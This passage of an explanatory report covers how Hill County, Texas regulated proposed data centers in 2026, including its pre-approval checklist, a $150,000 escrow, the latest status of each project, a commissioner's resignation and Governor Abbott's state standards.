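Before they adjourned on 4 June, the commissioners adopted a review policy that members of the residents' movement had first proposed. It covers data centers, battery storage, power plants, renewable energy and other large developments. A developer must submit a full package of plans and studies before asking the county for any approval, agreement or other discretionary action.

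The package has to identify the project's owners and describe its site plan, water use, wastewater, electrical equipment, air emissions, noise, lighting and hazardous materials. Technical studies must examine the effects on roads, groundwater, flooding, emergency services and neighboring land. The commissioners also responded to comments at the meeting by adding three requirements:

- an estimate of the water that construction will use;
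- an evacuation plan to go with the plan for hazardous materials;
- notice to neighbors, through signs near the site and in a newspaper.

The developer must also put $150,000 in escrow so that the county can hire independent engineers to check the plans. The commissioners voted to seek proposals from engineering firms. The sum is about 0.25% of Aquila's grid deposit, so it would not deter a serious developer, but it would let a small county question technical claims without spending its own money. An engineer could ask, for example, whether a "closed loop" includes cooling towers that evaporate water.

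The commissioners also passed a proclamation based on a draft by residents. It tells developers to contact county departments early and lists the county's existing powers over roads, drainage, floodplains and subdivisions. The Lakelander reported that the proclamation requires projects to comply with applicable laws and engineering standards, which they already had to do.

These measures addressed some of the complaints about secrecy. Neighbors of a project covered by the policy would no longer have to rely on rumors, and officials would have a list of questions to ask. But the checklist doesn't limit noise or water use, so a developer could submit every study and still propose a campus that residents found intolerable.

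### When a developer can avoid the checklist

The checklist applies only when a developer asks the county for something. A company that buys farmland outside a city may not need to ask for much, as the table shows.

| Request to the county | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|
| Tax abatement | Pay the full tax, as Nexus apparently chose to do |
| Road-use agreement | Build without one and rely on state permits for heavy trucks |
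| Subdivision approval | Buy whole parcels instead of dividing land |
| Floodplain permit | Keep construction out of areas likely to flood |
| Septic permit | Connect to a sewer, if one is available |

The septic permit is probably the hardest to avoid, and it was the only one that Brassell's letter to RCM Hill said the county required. A data center's workers would produce little enough sewage for an ordinary septic system, which the county can permit under state rules. But those rules are about whether the system will treat sewage safely. If the county refused a safe system because the developer had not submitted a noise study, it could face another lawsuit over its authority.

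Brassell told Goldenstein that the checklist drew its authority from several state laws and was on firmer legal ground than the moratorium. He was right that the county can ask questions before it signs a voluntary agreement. The policy is legally weaker if the county uses it to delay a permit that state law requires it to issue, or to demand information unrelated to the permit.

The commissioners had rescinded the tax abatement guidelines in April, so developers also had one less reason to submit the package. In July, Pauley thanked the commissioners for refusing an abatement to Gransolar, a solar company that had withdrawn its request. This was a victory for residents who opposed subsidies, but it gave the county no control over construction.

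An agreement can still help when a company wants one. On 9 June the commissioners accepted $50,000 from 3W Solar toward a road in Precinct 2 under a road-use agreement. Holcomb had voted against the company's tax abatement but said it had done a good job with the roads, Lakelander reported. The commissioners could get similar terms from a data center developer that needed their cooperation, but the checklist does not make a developer need it.

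A fire code would partly close the gap by allowing the county to require building permits. The county would then learn about every large commercial building in unincorporated areas before construction began.

On 4 June the commissioners put off a decision on the code, but Brassell said the state fire marshal's office was ready to help the county while it worked to hire its own fire marshal. It is unclear whether the county had filled the job or adopted a code by December.

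### What happened to the projects

The moratorium did not permanently stop any of the four known data center projects. The table gives the latest reported status of each, along with a new proposal from November.

| Project | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus | Under construction, with a second building due to start on 30 June | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
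| Project Aquila | Still proposed when RCM Hill settled in July | KXXV |
| Abbott Land Holdings | No longer needed a waiver after 4 June | The Lakelander |
| Provident | Withdrew from Hillsboro | Belefanti |
| Unnamed company | Exploring land outside Hillsboro in November | KXXV |

Aquila escaped the county's moratorium, but the state may still delay the project. Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals on 3 August, four days before the date RCM Hill had given for ERCOT to classify projects. It is not publicly known whether RCM Hill paid its deposit on time, so the project's place in Batch Zero is uncertain.

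Provident's withdrawal was what residents had wanted most. In March 2025 the Hillsboro city council had unanimously given conditional consent to a municipal management district, a special local district that could help pay for the project's roads and pipes. The city stressed that this consent did not approve the data center itself.

Provident had to pay the city's economic development corporation for every month it extended the sale contract. The land was no longer under contract by August, but Belefanti did not report until 17 November that Provident had pulled out of its agreement to come to Hillsboro. The company may have kept talking to the city between those dates, or the news may have taken time to emerge.

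The moratorium probably had little to do with the withdrawal, since it almost certainly did not cover the site and had ended two months before the August announcement. Public opposition may have mattered more, but the city also had limited water, and Provident faced new uncertainty about state rules and the grid. The company is not known to have said publicly which of these was decisive.

The site could still attract another data center, because its heavy industrial zoning already allowed one. In the summer the city said it would consider a separate zoning class for data centers and send officials to visit some. By 30 July the economic development corporation was looking at changes to local ordinances (KXXV). A separate class could let the council decide where data centers may go and what conditions they must meet. Texas law often protects projects from rules adopted after their first permit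 application, so the city had reason to act before another developer applied.

New zoning would not cover the land that the unnamed company was exploring in November, because the land is outside the city limits. City officials stressed that this proposal was separate from Provident's. One developer's departure had therefore not ended the dispute for residents, and the next project might be in a place with weaker local controls.

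### Resignations and elections

Hawkins resigned from the commissioners court at the same 4 June meeting where he seconded the motion to rescind. He gave no reason. Voters first elected him in 2016, and his term was due to run through 2028. He still had to perform his duties until a successor took office. Lakelander reported that, according to Brassell, the parties' chairs in Precinct 3 could choose candidates for the November ballot because it was an election year.

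The dispute over the moratorium may have contributed to Hawkins's decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Holcomb and Crumpton both praised him at the meeting, which does not suggest a bitter personal split.

Texas elects county judges and the commissioners for Precincts 2 and 4 in the same years as its governor, so the seats held by Brassell, Crumpton and Lake were also due for election on 3 November. The parties had held their primaries in March, two months before the moratorium, and in a strongly Republican county the primary often matters more than the general election. Voters therefore had only a limited chance in November to reward or punish the three men for their votes.

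On 23 June the commissioners took no action on data centers, although residents again raised concerns (KXXV). At the same meeting they received two of the three resignations that left Emergency Services District 1 without a quorum. They planned a workshop for the following week to discuss how to proceed, according to KXXV's *Emergency service district members resign Tuesday in Hill County*. The county could ask developers for emergency plans, but it also needed a working board to help pay for the fire departments.

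### State standards and county powers

The state had more leverage over developers than Hill County did. In July, Diode Ventures, a Kansas company, dropped a proposed data center near Cedar Creek Lake in Henderson County, southeast of Dallas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Diode said it could not comply with the development standards Governor Abbott had set out in a June directive.

The Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards* (2026) quoted Abbott as saying that developers must put communities first, protect natural resources and the grid, and respect residents' quality of life. These standards addressed many of the concerns Hill County residents had raised, and they were broad enough to leave much room for disagreement about whether a project met them.

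In its letter, Diode gave more weight to local objections. The company wrote that comments from residents and local leaders had helped convince it that the site was too close to a rural residential community, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Henderson County data center plans scrapped by developer*. Abbott's directive probably strengthened those objections, but the case does not prove that the governor could have forced Diode to leave. A developer with its own power plant and no need for a grid connection might have been harder to persuade.

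Abbott's proposed ban on data centers in rural Texas could go further than the county's moratorium had tried to, without giving the commissioners any new power. Texas Scorecard's *Hill County Rescinds Moratorium on Data Center Construction* reported that Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller had called for a pause on construction. The county's April resolution, by contrast, had asked for more local authority, which would let commissioners decide which projects to accept.

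The reach of a statewide ban would depend heavily on how lawmakers defined "rural". A ban limited to counties with fewer than 50,000 people would cover Hill County, which has about 36,000, but not the site Diode gave up in Henderson County, which has more than 80,000. Giving counties authority over data centers would avoid that problem and let places that wanted data centers keep them, as Brassell had argued they should. But it could also pressure small counties to negotiate with companies that have far more money and expertise.

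Lawmakers could begin filing bills for the 2027 session on 9 November 2026. Until they change the law, Hill County can ask developers more questions than it could before May but still has no general power to refuse a data center. A new law might come too late to affect Nexus, because the Texas constitution restricts retroactive laws and lawmakers often exempt projects already under construction.
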